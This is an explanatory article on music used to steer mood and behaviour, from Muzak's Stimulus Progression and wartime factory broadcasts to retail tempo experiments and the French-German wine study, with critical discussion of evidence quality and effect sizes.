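# Music and other media tuned to steer mood and behaviour: from Muzak to personalised AI generators

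## How can music change what people feel and do?

Functional music is music made or chosen for its effect on the listener, such as faster work, longer sleep or more spending. People sang work songs long before anyone sold recordings, but selling functional music became a business in the 1930s, when the American company Muzak began piping background music into shops and workplaces. Software can now generate such music for one person and alter it as they listen.

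A factory that subscribed to Muzak in the 1940s played the same programme to everyone on the floor. According to Sylwia Makomaska's short history *Muzak, or "more than music"*, published by Strefa Psychologii Muzyki, the company required instrumental arrangements, because words made people think, with a familiar tune in front and no improvisation, syncopation or sudden change of mood. Endel, a German company founded in 2018, says its app instead generates sound on each listener's own device from the weather, the time of day, walking pace and, if the listener wears an Apple Watch, heart rate. TechRadar's *Stay calm, stay focused, stay energised* reports that the app can change the music's pace by comparing the listener's current heart rate with their resting one.

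The factory and the app rest on the same assumption: that sound shifts feeling or behaviour predictably enough to be worth paying for.

### Valence and arousal

Affect is the general term in psychology for feeling states, including emotions and moods. *Emotional responses to music* (Juslin and Västfjäll, 2008) defines emotions as fairly intense, directed at some object and lasting from minutes to a few hours, while moods are fainter, have no clear object and can last for days. According to the paper, music mostly produces emotions, lasting roughly 5 to 40 minutes. Many researchers and the companies use "mood" for both.

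Researchers usually measure affect on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). One common instrument, the Affect Grid, is a nine-by-nine square on which a person marks a single X, further right for more pleasant and higher up for more activated. Contentment would be marked at the lower right and rage at the upper left. Fear and anger fall in much the same place, and a single X can't show that a song has left a listener happy and sad at once. Juslin and Västfjäll think this second problem counts against using the two scales for music, because listeners often report mixed feelings.

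A listener can recognise a funeral march as mournful without feeling sad, so it also matters whether an experimenter asks what the music expresses or what the listener feels. Much of the evidence on musical features concerns only the emotions people hear in the music.

### From sound to feeling

In most theories, an emotion starts with a judgement that an event helps or harms a person's goals. Music seldom does either, so it must usually arouse emotion in some other way. Juslin and Västfjäll searched two databases for articles from 1967 to 2007. One database had over a thousand on music and emotion, but they found only one article across both that set out to test a theory of how music causes emotion. They proposed six hypotheses about how it does so.

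Three of these mechanisms start from properties of the sound. In a brain stem reflex, a sudden, loud, dissonant or fast sound puts the nervous system on alert in under a second. In emotional contagion, the listener perceives an expression in the music, mimics it inwardly and comes to feel it, much as people catch a mood from a voice. Slow, low, quiet music, for example, resembles sad speech. Most music does not sound much like a voice, but Juslin and Västfjäll suggest that a specialised part of the brain may react to speed, loudness and roughness without distinguishing a violin from a voice. They concede that nobody had tested this. *The CODA Model*, a later review, records critics' complaint that contagion remained too loosely specified. Musical expectancy, the third mechanism, depends on the listener learning a style well enough to predict what comes next, so that a composer can delay or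 break the prediction. In one study, five-year-olds did not reject grossly wrong chords, while nine-year-olds laughed at them.

The other routes depend more on the listener's own life and imagination. Through evaluative conditioning, a piece that has repeatedly accompanied something pleasant or unpleasant comes to evoke the same feeling. The listener need not notice the pairing, and the association is hard to undo. Juslin and Västfjäll cite a 1992 experiment by Blair and Shimp in which people who had first heard a piece in an unpleasant situation later thought less of a product presented with it. Through episodic memory, a song reminds the listener of a particular event, often one from between the ages of 15 and 25, and the listener can usually say why the song moves them. People have the most control over visual imagery, in which they picture a landscape or a scene as they listen.

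A personalised system could draw on conditioning and memory in ways that a factory music programme could not. Muzak's arrangers could choose a tempo for the whole floor, but they could not know which tune had been playing when a particular worker got engaged. A service with years of one person's listening history might make a fair guess. This is inferred from theory rather than from an experiment on such a service.

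The 2008 list did not include rhythm. Several commentators wanted it added, arguing that a bodily rhythm such as the heartbeat falls into step with the beat (entrainment) and that this changes how the listener feels. Juslin and Västfjäll called this plausible but saw no strong evidence for it. Juslin still added it in his 2013 revision, *From everyday emotions to aesthetic emotions*. Juslin, Harmat and colleagues later tested the idea in *Rhythmic Entrainment of Heart Rate as a Mechanism for Musical Emotion Induction* (2024). They measured the heart rates of 36 listeners and set the music's tempo 3% or 30% above or below each person's current rate, while the listener either tapped along or sat still. The listeners' heart rates did not align with the beat, or even move towards it. Heart rate and arousal rose slightly whether the tempo was set above or below the listener's heart rate.

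Two older studies, from 1972 and 1993, reported that a beat could steer heart rate when experimenters kept adjusting it to the listener's heart in real time. Juslin and colleagues doubted their relevance because music does not normally adapt to a listener's heart rate, but some music now does, so the studies bear directly on the app. However, when Mütze and colleagues recreated the 1993 procedure in 2020, they found little sign that heart rate followed the beat. An app may well calm people, but the idea that a slowing beat slows the pulse has poor support.

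### Which features move which scale

In the cleanest experiment on felt emotion, *Effects of Musical Tempo and Mode on Arousal, Mood, and Spatial Abilities*, Husain, Thompson and Schellenberg (2002) edited one pianist's recording of a Mozart sonata into four versions. Each was fast or slow (165 or 60 beats per minute) and in a major or minor mode, the two scale patterns that Western listeners tend to hear as happy and sad. Each of 36 students heard one version. Tempo changed their arousal, and mode changed their mood. The experiment found no effect of tempo on mood or of mode on arousal, but these null results are weaker than the positive ones because only about nine students heard each version.

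The evidence on the remaining features is mostly about perceived emotion. In *Emotional expression in music*, Eerola, Friberg and Bresin (2013) varied six features across 200 short clips and asked 46 people, most of them musically experienced, how happy, sad, peaceful or scary each clip sounded. Mode mattered most overall, followed by tempo, pitch register, loudness, articulation (how smooth or clipped the notes are) and timbre (the tone colour that distinguishes a flute from a trumpet). Mode alone accounted for about half the variation in happy and sad ratings, but only 5 to 8% in peaceful and scary ratings, for which loudness mattered more.

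That fits other evidence linking loudness to arousal. *Acoustic Intensity Causes Perceived Changes in Arousal Levels in Music* inverted the loudness pattern of a piece by Dvořák, left everything else unchanged, and found that the arousal listeners heard in it inverted too. Timbre also affects perceived arousal. In *The function of timbre in the perception of affective intentions*, both Chinese and Western musicians heard brighter, noisier sounds as more aroused. The acoustic basis of valence was less clear, which may mean that it depends more on culture.

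Eerola and colleagues found that a plain sum of the features' separate effects predicted 77 to 89% of the variation in the ratings, with no reliable interactions. This is their most useful finding for anyone building a generator, because a designer could adjust tempo, mode and loudness almost independently. However, Færøvik and Specht (2026), in *The effect of tempi and mode*, did find an interaction among 1,280 online participants. Faster music sounded more vital in both modes, but a faster tempo reduced unease only in the major.

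Some evidence suggests that generated music can match a chosen point on the valence-arousal grid. In *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025), participants' ratings of AI-generated clips largely matched the intended valence and arousal. The hardest combination to produce was pleasant but calm, which is what relaxation apps sell.

### From sound to behaviour

Music can change what people do by setting a pace. People tap, walk and dance in time, and Juslin and colleagues note that people in every culture synchronise their movements to music. Legs and hands can follow a beat even though the heart does not, because they are under a different kind of control. People don't have to feel anything in particular for this to happen, so a quicker beat might speed up a bored packer.

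Music can also affect performance indirectly, by changing mood. Husain and colleagues were investigating the "Mozart effect", the claim that ten minutes of Mozart improves spatial reasoning. Their students did better on a paper-folding test after the fast versions of the music and after the major-key ones, and these differences paralleled the changes in arousal and mood. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the benefit of Mozart vanished once they adjusted statistically for arousal and mood. In another, which compared Mozart with a narrated story, people who preferred the story did better after hearing it. If the benefit comes from hearing something one likes, matching the stimulus to the person should matter more than choosing a particular composer.

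Mood also affects judgement. Juslin and Västfjäll collect studies in which people who had heard happy music counted to ten faster than people who had heard sad music, thought success more likely and rated advertisements more favourably. These indirect measures are useful because they are less open to demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter wants and act accordingly. Juslin and Västfjäll also report, counterintuitively, that happy music was associated with lower intentions to buy in a shop, so making people feel good does not necessarily make them spend more.

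Finally, music can bring an idea to mind. Carols in a department store in November may remind a shopper who came in for socks that there are presents to buy, even if the shopper dislikes carols. The music influences the choice by changing which options the person thinks of.

### How large is an effect?

Researchers express the size of such changes in standard units. The most common is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. Suppose people rate their calm from 0 to 100. Without music, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 20, so about two-thirds of people fall between 30 and 70. With music, the average is 54. Then d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2, which psychologists usually call small.

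If we pick one person at random from each group, the exposed person scores 4 points higher on average, but the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28. A gap of zero is therefore 4/28, or about 0.14, standard deviations below the average gap, and 56% of a bell curve lies above that point. So the exposed person is calmer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

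One listener would struggle to notice a change this small, but it matters more across a large audience, especially at the extremes. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 67,000 people in a million would rate their calm above 80 without the music, and about 97,000 would with it.

The other common measure, r, is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation that two variables have in common. *Perception and Modeling of Affective Qualities of Musical Instrument Sounds* reports r = 0.62 between the pitch register of single instrument sounds and the pleasantness of the emotion listeners heard in them, which means the two share 38% of their variation. A d of 0.2 between two groups of equal size corresponds to an r of about 0.1, or 1% of the variation.

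### What a listener may or may not know

"Did they notice the music?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

- **That media is playing.** Makomaska describes muzak as acoustic wallpaper that people notice only when it stops.
- **That AI made it.** An Endel subscriber has presumably read as much; someone who meets the same sound in a streaming playlist may not have.
- **That it affects them.** A person can hear every note and still be wrong about this. On Juslin and Västfjäll's account, listeners have little conscious access to reflexes, conditioning or contagion, and may be unable to explain a feeling that arrives by those routes.
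- **What it is meant to achieve.** Someone who presses "Focus" knows one purpose. There may be others: as Musicology Now's *Welcome to the Sound Wellness Revolution* points out, streaming services pay by the stream, so a supplier of background sound also gains when people leave it running.

People may respond differently when they know that something is meant to influence them. Juslin and Västfjäll describe experiments from 1954 in which the psychologist Gregory Razran used free lunches to make people like certain music and pictures more. This worked, at least on people who did not know what the lunches were for.

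Influence is covert when the person does not know of its presence, effect or purpose. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. A runner who puts on fast music to keep going has used their judgement, even if they could not explain how the music helps. A shop that played sad songs because lonely customers buy more would be exploiting a weakness in its customers' judgement. This might still be manipulation if a sign on the door disclosed it, since philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

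## Did music make workers more productive?

Thomas Edison, who sold phonographs, was among the first to test how recorded music affected people. According to *Muzak* (Jones and Schumacher, 1992), he played records to workers in his own factories in 1915 and concluded that music could help solve industrial problems. In the early 1920s, his company gave customers mood-change charts to note how they felt before and after listening, then used the results to advertise records by the moods they supposedly produced. The charts were weak evidence because there was no comparison group that sat quietly for the same few minutes, and anyone who read the form could guess what the company hoped to see.

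Factory owners who rented loudspeakers hoped music would make their workers produce more. Output is easier to measure than mood, but surprisingly few people measured it properly.

### How Muzak ordered its music

Muzak's main product for workplaces was Stimulus Progression, a method of ordering tunes. The company first rated every arrangement in its library. Jones and Schumacher describe a scale from 1 (slow and mellow) to 5 (bright and upbeat), based on tempo, rhythm, instrumentation and orchestra size. Lanza (1994), in *Elevator Music*, credits the idea of such a rating system to Waddill Catchings, an investment banker who became Muzak's president.

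Programmers then built 15-minute blocks that started with the least stimulating tune and finished with the most. A block might open with strings rated 2 and close with brass rated 5. Fifteen minutes of silence followed, because Muzak believed continuous music lost its effect. The next block then started again from the bottom of the scale.

The last step was to fit the blocks to the working day. Muzak assumed that workers flagged in mid-morning and again in the afternoon, and it timed its programmes to give them a lift at those hours. Lanza reports that the company used a second scale for this, running from "gloomy" at −3 to "ecstatic" at +8. It called the rise in stimulation the Ascending Curve and set it against a "fatigue curve" for the average worker. Nobody measured the workers actually in the room. (An employer who wanted to do so now, with AI that reads emotions from faces or pulses,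 would run into a ban in EU law.)

The silences may also have had a commercial use. Lanza describes an hour of Muzak as four blocks, with softer music for offices in the first and third and louder, brassier music for factories in the second and fourth. An engineer devised a tone that automatically switched off the music in factories that wanted quiet quarter-hours. One line could therefore serve both offices and factories, with music for one playing during the other's silence.

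Lanza dates Stimulus Progression to the late 1940s, but Jones and Schumacher trace its rationale to military research from the early 1960s. If both accounts are right, Muzak sold the method for more than a decade before the research that came to justify it. That research also involved tasks quite different from packing boxes, such as tracking targets on a radar screen. It suggested that music in ascending order of stimulation kept people more consistently alert on those tasks.

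Muzak did collect its own figures. Jones and Schumacher cite a 1958 study at Lever Brothers in which typing errors fell by 38.6% among staff who typed cheques. Lanza cites a 1947 study of the Army Map Service by Richard Cardinell, who became Muzak's research director. In that study, 88.7% of employees agreed that Muzak helped them in their work, but only 44.5% of supervisors saw any boost in production efficiency. Mood Media's *Stimulus Progression*, a page in the company's online archive, still refers to "several studies" showing higher productivity and lower blood pressure, without naming any.

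### Music While You Work

On 23 June 1940, the BBC began broadcasting *Music While You Work* to British factories. The programme played half an hour of continuous live music twice a day, with no announcements between tunes. Walmsley (2015) writes that by its third anniversary it reached 7,000 factories and four million workers. The BBC said factories had initiated the programme, but *Instrumental music?* (2006), a history based on the archives, argues that it came mainly from the top down, and that its backers wanted to humanise the workplace but cared more about output.

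Like Muzak, it kept the volume steady and avoided "hot" jazz, but the two services differed over whether workers should notice the music. Muzak wanted its wordless arrangements to go unnoticed, and Cardinell thought a programme could sometimes raise production even if it completely ignored employees' preferences. Wynford Reynolds, who ran the BBC programme, wanted tunes that workers already knew. *Music and War Work*, a 1943 summary of his conclusions, lists singing, humming and whistling as signs that the music was working. Reynolds recommended it for monotonous, repetitive jobs. He thought it unsuitable for office staff, although Muzak supplied offices, and said his advice on cheerful tempos did not apply to highly skilled workmen.

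Reynolds also warned factories not to think of tempo in terms of "working speeds", but the beat may have set the pace anyway. *Music While You Work* (1946), a newspaper summary of Australian government findings, reports that slow crooners reduced output at a wartime ammunition factory because operators tended to fall in with the rhythm. Very slow waltzes and rumbas also reduced output. This fits the earlier point that hands can follow a beat, and it means the wrong record could cost an employer money.

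Reynolds claimed that music chosen on his principles raised production by 12.5 to 15% for an hour or an hour and a half after each programme. Some factories reported larger effects to the BBC. Walmsley quotes one that reported a 20% fall in output when its set was off for a week. Another reported that its fuse shop produced 22.1% more in the year after the programme arrived, but many other wartime changes could have affected output over that year.

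### The paper-cracker experiment

The best early evidence came from researchers with no commercial interest in the result. In 1937 two psychologists, S. Wyatt and J. N. Langdon, published a report for Britain's Medical Research Council on women and girls who made paper crackers. *Music in Factory*, a newspaper account from that April, describes 24 weeks of trials with a gramophone and loudspeakers. Output rose by 6% on average when music played from 10 to 11.15 in the morning, by 4.4% when it played in alternate half-hours, and by 2.6% when it played twice in a spell of work. When the experimenters stopped the music for five weeks, output gradually sank to its original level.

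That last stage makes the study more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. If the women had just been getting faster with practice, they should have stayed fast. It is puzzling that they slowed down only gradually, because music that worked by setting a pace or lifting a mood should have stopped working on the day it stopped playing. Perhaps the women had picked up quicker habits that took time to fade, or something else in the factory was changing.

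The effect depended on the kind of music. One-steps, a brisk ballroom dance, worked best, followed by foxtrots and waltzes. Marches came fourth out of five even though they were lively, so a quick beat can't fully explain the results. The workers said they worked better because they talked less, according to Taranaki Central Press' *Monotonous Jobs* (1937).

There are two reasons to be careful with the numbers. First, the size of the experiment is unclear. *Music in Factory* gives 68 workers and Lanza gives twelve, and with only twelve, one or two people could move the average a good deal. Second, the gain depends on the period measured. The Taranaki report gives increases of 6.2 to 11.3% in different tests, but only 2.6 to 6% over the whole day.

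The BBC's figure shrinks in the same way. Suppose output rose by 12.5 to 15% for an hour to an hour and a half after each of two programmes, and was otherwise unchanged. That is two to three better hours in an eight-hour shift, so the gain over the day is between 12.5% × 2/8 and 15% × 3/8, or roughly 3 to 6%. This is close to what Wyatt and Langdon found. The match may be a coincidence, but a gain of a few per cent is at least believable.

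### Why the early gains are hard to credit

Hardly any wartime factory had a control group of similar workers who went without music over the same weeks. Without one, a manager would credit the music for gains that came from other causes, such as practice, a new machine or a rush order.

Many factories did not measure output at all. *Music in War Plants* (Beckett, 1943), published by the US War Production Board, reports a survey of 100 war plants. The conductor Wheeler Beckett asked three or four officials in each plant, along with workers and foremen, whether they thought music increased production. Among the 76 plants that used recorded music, 57% of the answers were yes. Only plants with more than an hour of music per shift estimated the increase, usually at between 5 and 10%. Half of the programmes were less than five months old, so any boost from novelty had barely had time to wear off.

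Two years later the Industrial Welfare Society asked 217 British firms similar questions. The Otago Daily Times' *Music in Work Rooms* (1945) reports that only 10% claimed higher production. Another 35% said that output was unchanged but attention had improved, and 55% said that the atmosphere was better. These figures add up to 100%, so each firm was apparently counted only once, and the 10% is not strictly comparable with Beckett's 57%. Still, the gap suggests that such results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Beckett, who was enthusiastic about music, concluded that its main value lay in relaxing tension and making work more pleasant, not in speeding people up.

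Workers' beliefs about their own output are also unreliable evidence. William McGehee and James Gardner reported in 1949 that music made no clear difference to the output of women doing a complex job in a rug factory, though many of the women believed that it helped. Lanza's summary of H. C. Smith's industrial research from the same decade records that 75% of the workforce favoured well-programmed music, but this is a finding about taste rather than output.

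Expectations can also change output itself. In a year-long experiment at four plants owned by one company, King gave managers invented reports about earlier results from reorganising jobs. Productivity rose under the managers who expected it to. The experiment did not involve music, but a manager who had just paid for loudspeakers would have had similar hopes, and could have pushed workers a little harder without realising it. Beckett, by contrast, found one or two plants where music did not have the intended effect because workers suspected they were being experimented on.

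Some of the early researchers had ties to companies that sold music or sound systems to workplaces. Beckett's report mentions only one earlier American investigation under controlled conditions, by Harold Burris-Meyer and Richard Cardinell of the Stevens Institute. According to Lanza, both men later put Stimulus Progression into practice at Muzak. In *Attitudes Toward Types of Industrial Music* (1943), Kerr gave his address as RCA Victor, which sold sound systems to factories. These ties don't make the results false, but a company that runs ten studies and advertises the best two will look impressive even if music does nothing, and outsiders can't tell how many studies it did not publish. *Music on the Job* (1961), a review of the research up to that point, concluded that nobody had proved the claims of increased production.

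### Inspectors, students and clerks

Later researchers used proper comparison groups. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Three Sound Backgrounds on a Simulated Quality Control Inspection Task*, a study funded by the US government, Warner (1974) had 40 male students look for broken solder lines in pictures of printed circuits, about 4% of which were faulty. They worked for 14 hours over three days. Ten students worked to Muzak-like music, ten to a radio they could tune but not turn off, ten to one-second bursts of noise every five seconds and ten in silence.

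Each student had 265 defects to find. On average, students missed 5.5 with music, 7.2 with the radio, 11.5 with noise and 19.4 in silence. Music therefore cut misses by about 72% compared with silence, a very large effect for this literature. But bursts of noise also cut them by 41%, so much of the benefit probably came from having any sound at all. Few real workplaces are as quiet as the soundproof chamber, about five feet square, where each student sat alone looking at a new slide every 30 seconds.

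Warner did not set out to test Muzak's theory, but his results bear on it. The groups differed reliably in only ten of the 53 quarter-hours, and those ten were scattered over the three days instead of clustered in the hours when workers supposedly flag. The students with music performed steadily, although it played continuously. If music needed regular silences to keep working, their performance should have declined somewhat by the third day.

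Studies of short office tasks have had mixed results. In the first of two experiments by Mayfield and Moss (1989), 44 business students collected share prices and calculated the weekly percentage changes, with fast music, slow music or no music. The groups did not differ in the quantity or quality of their work. However, with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, around d = 1. Mayfield and Moss also found that people given easy maths problems completed more of them with rock music than with a heartbeat sound or in a control condition.

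*Listen While You Work* (Oldham, Cummings and colleagues, 1995) reports the most informative test in a real workplace. It studied 256 office employees across 32 jobs at an American retailer, 150 of whom said they would like to use a personal stereo at work. The researchers picked 75 of the 150 at random and let them listen to whatever they liked on headphones for four weeks. The other 181 employees worked without them.

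Oldham, in *Can personal stereos improve productivity?*, gives the results for managers. Compared with the previous four weeks, hourly performance rose by 10.2% among the listeners and by 3.9% among the rest, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. A factory that had simply compared before with after would have credited the music with the full 10.2%. The benefit was concentrated in simple jobs:

| Type of job | Gain with stereo | Gain without | Difference |
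|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (such as data entry) | 14% | 4.1% | 9.9 points |
| Complex (such as account analysis) | 6.3% | 2.6% | 3.7 points |

Oldham attributes the difference to the headsets, but the design does not quite support that conclusion. Of the 181 people without stereos, 75 had wanted one but were not selected, and 106 had not wanted one. The clean comparison is between the volunteers who got stereos and the 75 who did not, since only chance separated them. The other 106 may have differed from the start, in their jobs or their attitude to the company. Even the comparison among volunteers would be flawed, because someone who is refused a stereo and then watches a colleague enjoy one may well work less hard. The control group did report more fatigue by the end.

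Increased relaxation explained the gain in performance better than any other change that Oldham and colleagues measured. Listeners also reported fewer distractions and more enthusiasm, but neither accounted for the gain. The relaxation finding is nearly the opposite of Muzak's theory that tired workers needed more and more stimulation, and close to what Beckett had concluded from his conversations in war plants. The type of music made no difference, but the listeners had chosen it themselves, so the comparison between types is weak evidence of what would happen if a manager chose for everyone.

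### Which tasks benefit

A 2011 meta-analysis by Juliane Kämpfe, Peter Sedlmeier and Frank Renkewitz combined the results of many studies on background music and adult listeners, and found an overall effect of about zero. They thought that positive and negative effects had probably cancelled each other out. Background music disturbed reading and slightly impaired memory, but it improved sporting performance and emotional reactions, and people tended to act faster when the music was faster.

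This explanation is plausible, and it matches the split in Oldham's office. But almost any null result can be divided afterwards into tasks where performance rose and tasks where it fell, and few of the studies allowed the researchers to calculate the effects they needed. The case for a split is stronger because in 1943 Reynolds had already limited his recommendation to repetitive work, long before anyone had a null result to explain.

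Recent workplace research addresses somewhat different questions. Neuroscience News' *Music Choice Can Harm Productivity* describes an Ohio State University study in which background music that did not suit employees' needs at the time affected their energy, mood and performance. This supports letting people choose their music, but comparing suitable with unsuitable music can't show that either is better than no music. In another field experiment, described by the American Association for Physician Leadership, half of 150 employees listened to music for two workdays while the other half listened to none. A coworker paired with each employee then rated how engaged that employee seemed. In a related experiment with a video, people who thought a man was listening for leisure judged him a weaker performer and treated him more rudely. Ratings like these measure reputation, so they could fall while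 output rose. Trials of modern "focus" music mostly measure attention over minutes, not output over a shift.

Music most plausibly raises output in simple, repetitive work that involves little reading, such as packing, data entry and visual inspection, especially when workers like the music and would otherwise be bored or in near silence. A reasonable guess is a gain of 3 to 6% over a day. Oldham's figure of almost 10 points for simple jobs is better treated as an upper limit, because it comes from volunteers in their first four weeks with a new privilege. There is much less reason to expect a gain in complex jobs, and someone who spends the day reading contracts will probably do slightly worse with music on.

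## How much does background music change what people buy?

The effect of music is easier to measure in a shop than in a factory, because a till records every purchase. Its use in shops is also more ethically awkward, because shoppers may buy things they otherwise wouldn't have, while factory packers who work faster to music may at least enjoy the shift more.

### Milliman's supermarket and restaurant

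The idea that slow music makes people spend more comes largely from two experiments by Ronald Milliman, an American marketing researcher. One, published in 1982, ran for nine weeks in a single supermarket, which played slow instrumental music, fast instrumental music or none. Retail Design Lab's *Speed of movement of the consumer* gives the slow music as 72 beats per minute and the fast as 92 or more. When the music was slow, shoppers walked more slowly and the shop sold more. Gambero Rosso's *Classical Music encourages us to choose more expensive wines* puts the difference in spending at about 38%.

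The usual explanation is that people who walk more slowly notice more products. *Effects of Music on Consumer Behavior*, a student review of this research, reports that shoppers' pace with slow music did not differ significantly from their pace with no music. So the fast music may have hurried people past the shelves, and playing no music might have worked nearly as well as playing slow music.

Milliman's second experiment, published in 1986, covered 1,382 customers of one restaurant on Fridays and Saturdays over eight weeks. He based his definitions of slow music (72 beats per minute or fewer) and fast music (94 or more) on how patrons had classified the tempo. Diners stayed longer with slow music and bought more alcohol. In RNZ's *How music can influence our purchasing habits*, the music psychologist Adrian North describes restaurant research from the 1980s in which diners stayed about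 15 minutes longer with slow music. However, Malcman, Azar and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts* that Milliman ignored the number of people at each table. Large parties tend to stay longer and drink more, so a few more of them on the slow nights would have looked like an effect of tempo.

The supermarket figure is hard to believe as a general rule. North told RNZ he was surprised that Australian supermarkets did not adjust their playlists to influence spending. Supermarkets compete fiercely over much smaller gains, so it would be very surprising if they ignored music that could raise sales by a third. A simpler explanation is that most of them would gain far less than that.

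### Later tests of tempo

Herrington and Capella (1996), in *Effects of music in service environments*, ran another supermarket test and found no observable effect of tempo or volume. Shoppers who liked the music stayed longer and spent more, but the researchers could not control who liked it, and people in a good mood with time to spare may well enjoy both the music and the shopping.

Herrington and Capella's null result is weak evidence too, because they studied only 140 shoppers. Suppose the average basket costs €20 and the standard deviation is also €20, which is plausible because some people buy a pint of milk and others a week's food. A 4% rise in spending is then an effect size (d) of 0.04. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group, which here means 10,000 with music and 10,000 without. With 70 in each group, it could reliably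 detect only a rise of about 48% or more, so Herrington and Capella could easily have missed an effect as large as Milliman's.

Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2011), in *It is all in the mix*, varied the tempo and mode of the music in three Swiss department stores. Their four playlists of pop and rock songs combined a slow or fast tempo (below 95 or above 135 beats per minute) with a major or minor mode. The stores sold more with slow music than with fast music only when the songs were in the minor mode. This is odd if slow music works by slowing people's steps, because a slow song in a major key should do that just as well.

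The Swiss result also rests on only 12 days of data. All three stores played the same playlist at the same time, so each playlist got one Thursday, one Friday and one Saturday. The researchers analysed hourly takings at 60 checkouts and adjusted for the weather, the week and the day of the week. But a local festival or a good sale can affect every checkout in a building at once, and one such day could have produced much of the pattern.

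Klemens Knoeferle, who led that study, later ran a larger one in six small grocery shops in Oslo. The shops played fast, catchy songs by artists such as Lady Gaga, calm ballads or no music, and the researchers tracked how busy each shop was (BI Norwegian Business School, 2017). The trial ran for four hours a day, six days a week, for six weeks and produced more than 43,000 receipts.

*An upbeat crowd* (Knoeferle, Paus and Vossen, 2017) reports that people spent most when shops were moderately busy and less when they were nearly empty or packed. In packed shops, fast music more than made up for the drop, with customers buying more items but not more expensive ones. When shops were quiet or moderately busy, neither fast nor slow music made any difference. This is roughly the opposite of what Milliman found, although a small, crowded shop is not much like an American supermarket. The study was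 designed to test whether music could offset crowding, so the result is more credible than one picked out afterwards, but it covered only six shops.

In the largest test of tempo, Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman randomly assigned all 140 Dutch branches of a beauty chain to slow or fast playlists for six weeks in spring 2024 (*Background Music in Retail*, 2025). Branches with slow music had slightly lower sales, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

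The chain disguised its sales figures by dividing them all by a fixed number. In these units, the smaller types of branch took roughly 200 a week and the busiest roughly 500. The estimated effect of slow music was −7, with a 95% range from about −41 to +26. A 38% gain like Milliman's would have been at least about 76 units, so the trial rules out an effect near that size for this chain. It can't rule out a 5% gain, which would be about 10 to 25 units.

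Krywuczky and colleagues found that slow music raised "Member Sales Participation", a measure of sales to members of the chain's loyalty scheme. They had predicted a stronger effect on members, who visit more often and so hear more of the music. But the measure was higher in the smaller branches than in the busiest ones, which sold more than twice as much. This suggests that it is a percentage rather than an amount of money. If so, it could have risen partly because everyone else bought less.

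Tempo has a clearer effect on how long people sit in a restaurant than on how much they spend. Malcman and colleagues randomly assigned evenings at an Italian restaurant in Tel Aviv to slow songs, fast songs or the usual mixed playlist, and collected data on 282 tables of one or two adults. Diners stayed for 80 minutes on average with slow music, 69 with the usual playlist and 57 with fast music. The bills did not differ. Tips were higher with fast music than with the usual playlist, after adjustment for factors such as the size of the bill.

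The waiters also heard the music, so meals may have been shorter on fast nights because they brought the food and the bill sooner, rather than because diners responded to the tempo. The cause hardly matters to the owner. Over a four-hour evening with a queue at the door, a table serves about 4.2 parties if each stays 57 minutes, compared with 3 if each stays 80 minutes. A busy restaurant could therefore make more money from fast music without anyone ordering more, but one with empty tables would gain nothing from hurrying people out.

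### French wine and German wine

Music may also change which product people choose, by bringing an idea to mind. The most famous test comes from Adrian North, David Hargreaves and Jennifer McKendrick at the University of Leicester, who published a short report in *Nature* in 1997. Browne (1997), in *Chardonnay Chauvinism*, describes the set-up. A supermarket display offered four French and four German wines, matched for price and dryness and marked with national flags. Over two weeks it played French accordion music and German beer-cellar tunes on alternate days, and the researchers swapped the bottles' positions halfway through. Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* gives the sales:

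| Music | French bottles | German bottles | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German | 12 | 22 | 35% |

The odds that a bottle sold was French were 40 to 8, or 5, when French music played and 12 to 22, or about 0.55, when German music played. The odds ratio is therefore about 9, which is a very large effect for a change in background music.

If each of the 82 bottles were a separate choice, the 95% range around that ratio would run from about 3 to 26. But the experimenters assigned music by day, so anything else that differed between days, such as one customer stocking up for a party or a promotion on German sausages, could have affected the sale of several bottles at once. The experiment lasted two weeks, so it has at most 14 independent units.

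Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of purchases per day and ρ measures how alike purchases on the same day are, apart from the effect of the music. Here m is about 6. If ρ were 0.3, the divisor would be about 2.5, and the 82 bottles would carry as much information as 33 independent ones. The range for the odds ratio would then run from about 1.8 to 46. So grouping by day probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it makes the odds ratio of 9 a very loose estimate. Sales figures for each day would be needed to show how consistent the pattern was, because totals can't show this.

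The music did not necessarily increase the supermarket's wine sales. Customers were choosing between wines that differed little except in country of origin, and the study had no days without music for comparison. North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999), in *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, argue that music with strong national associations activates related knowledge, which then influences which bottle people choose. A shop that makes similar profits on both wines has no financial reason to influence that choice.

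### What the wine buyers said

Browne reports that 44 customers, about half of the buyers, filled in a questionnaire. Only six said the type of music had influenced their choice.

Many of the other 38 may have been right that the music didn't influence them, though people often retell this as if they were all wrong. The French share was 48 percentage points higher with French music. If the music caused that whole difference, it changed the choice of at least 48% of buyers, or about 21 of the 44. The rest might have bought the same wine either way, and most people preferred French wine in general. So perhaps 15 of the 38 were influenced without saying so. Some of them may have suspected it and not wanted to admit it to a researcher, though people also misreport such influences sincerely.

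Whether people say music influences them also depends on what they are asked. *Research*, a page by Soundtrack Your Brand, which sells music to businesses, cites an MRC Data survey in which 54.9% of Americans said they had stayed longer at a business because of its music. People seem readier to accept that music affects them in general than that it affected their choice of a particular bottle.

### Attempts to repeat the wine study

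*In-store selection of wine* (2003), the closest published repeat, found that varying the music had no significant effect on which wines 435 visitors to a wine shop bought. The sample was much larger than the original's, although some visitors may not have bought anything. Another difference is that people who go to a specialist wine shop may already know what they want, while a supermarket shopper may be happy with any dry white at the right price.

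*In-store music and wine sales* (2024), published in a school magazine, describes a small repeat of the experiment in one Welsh shop, where the proportion of French bottles sold rose significantly when French music played. All 40 customers surveyed could name the music's country of origin. But the analysis treated each bottle as an independent choice, so it has the same flaw as the original, on a smaller scale.

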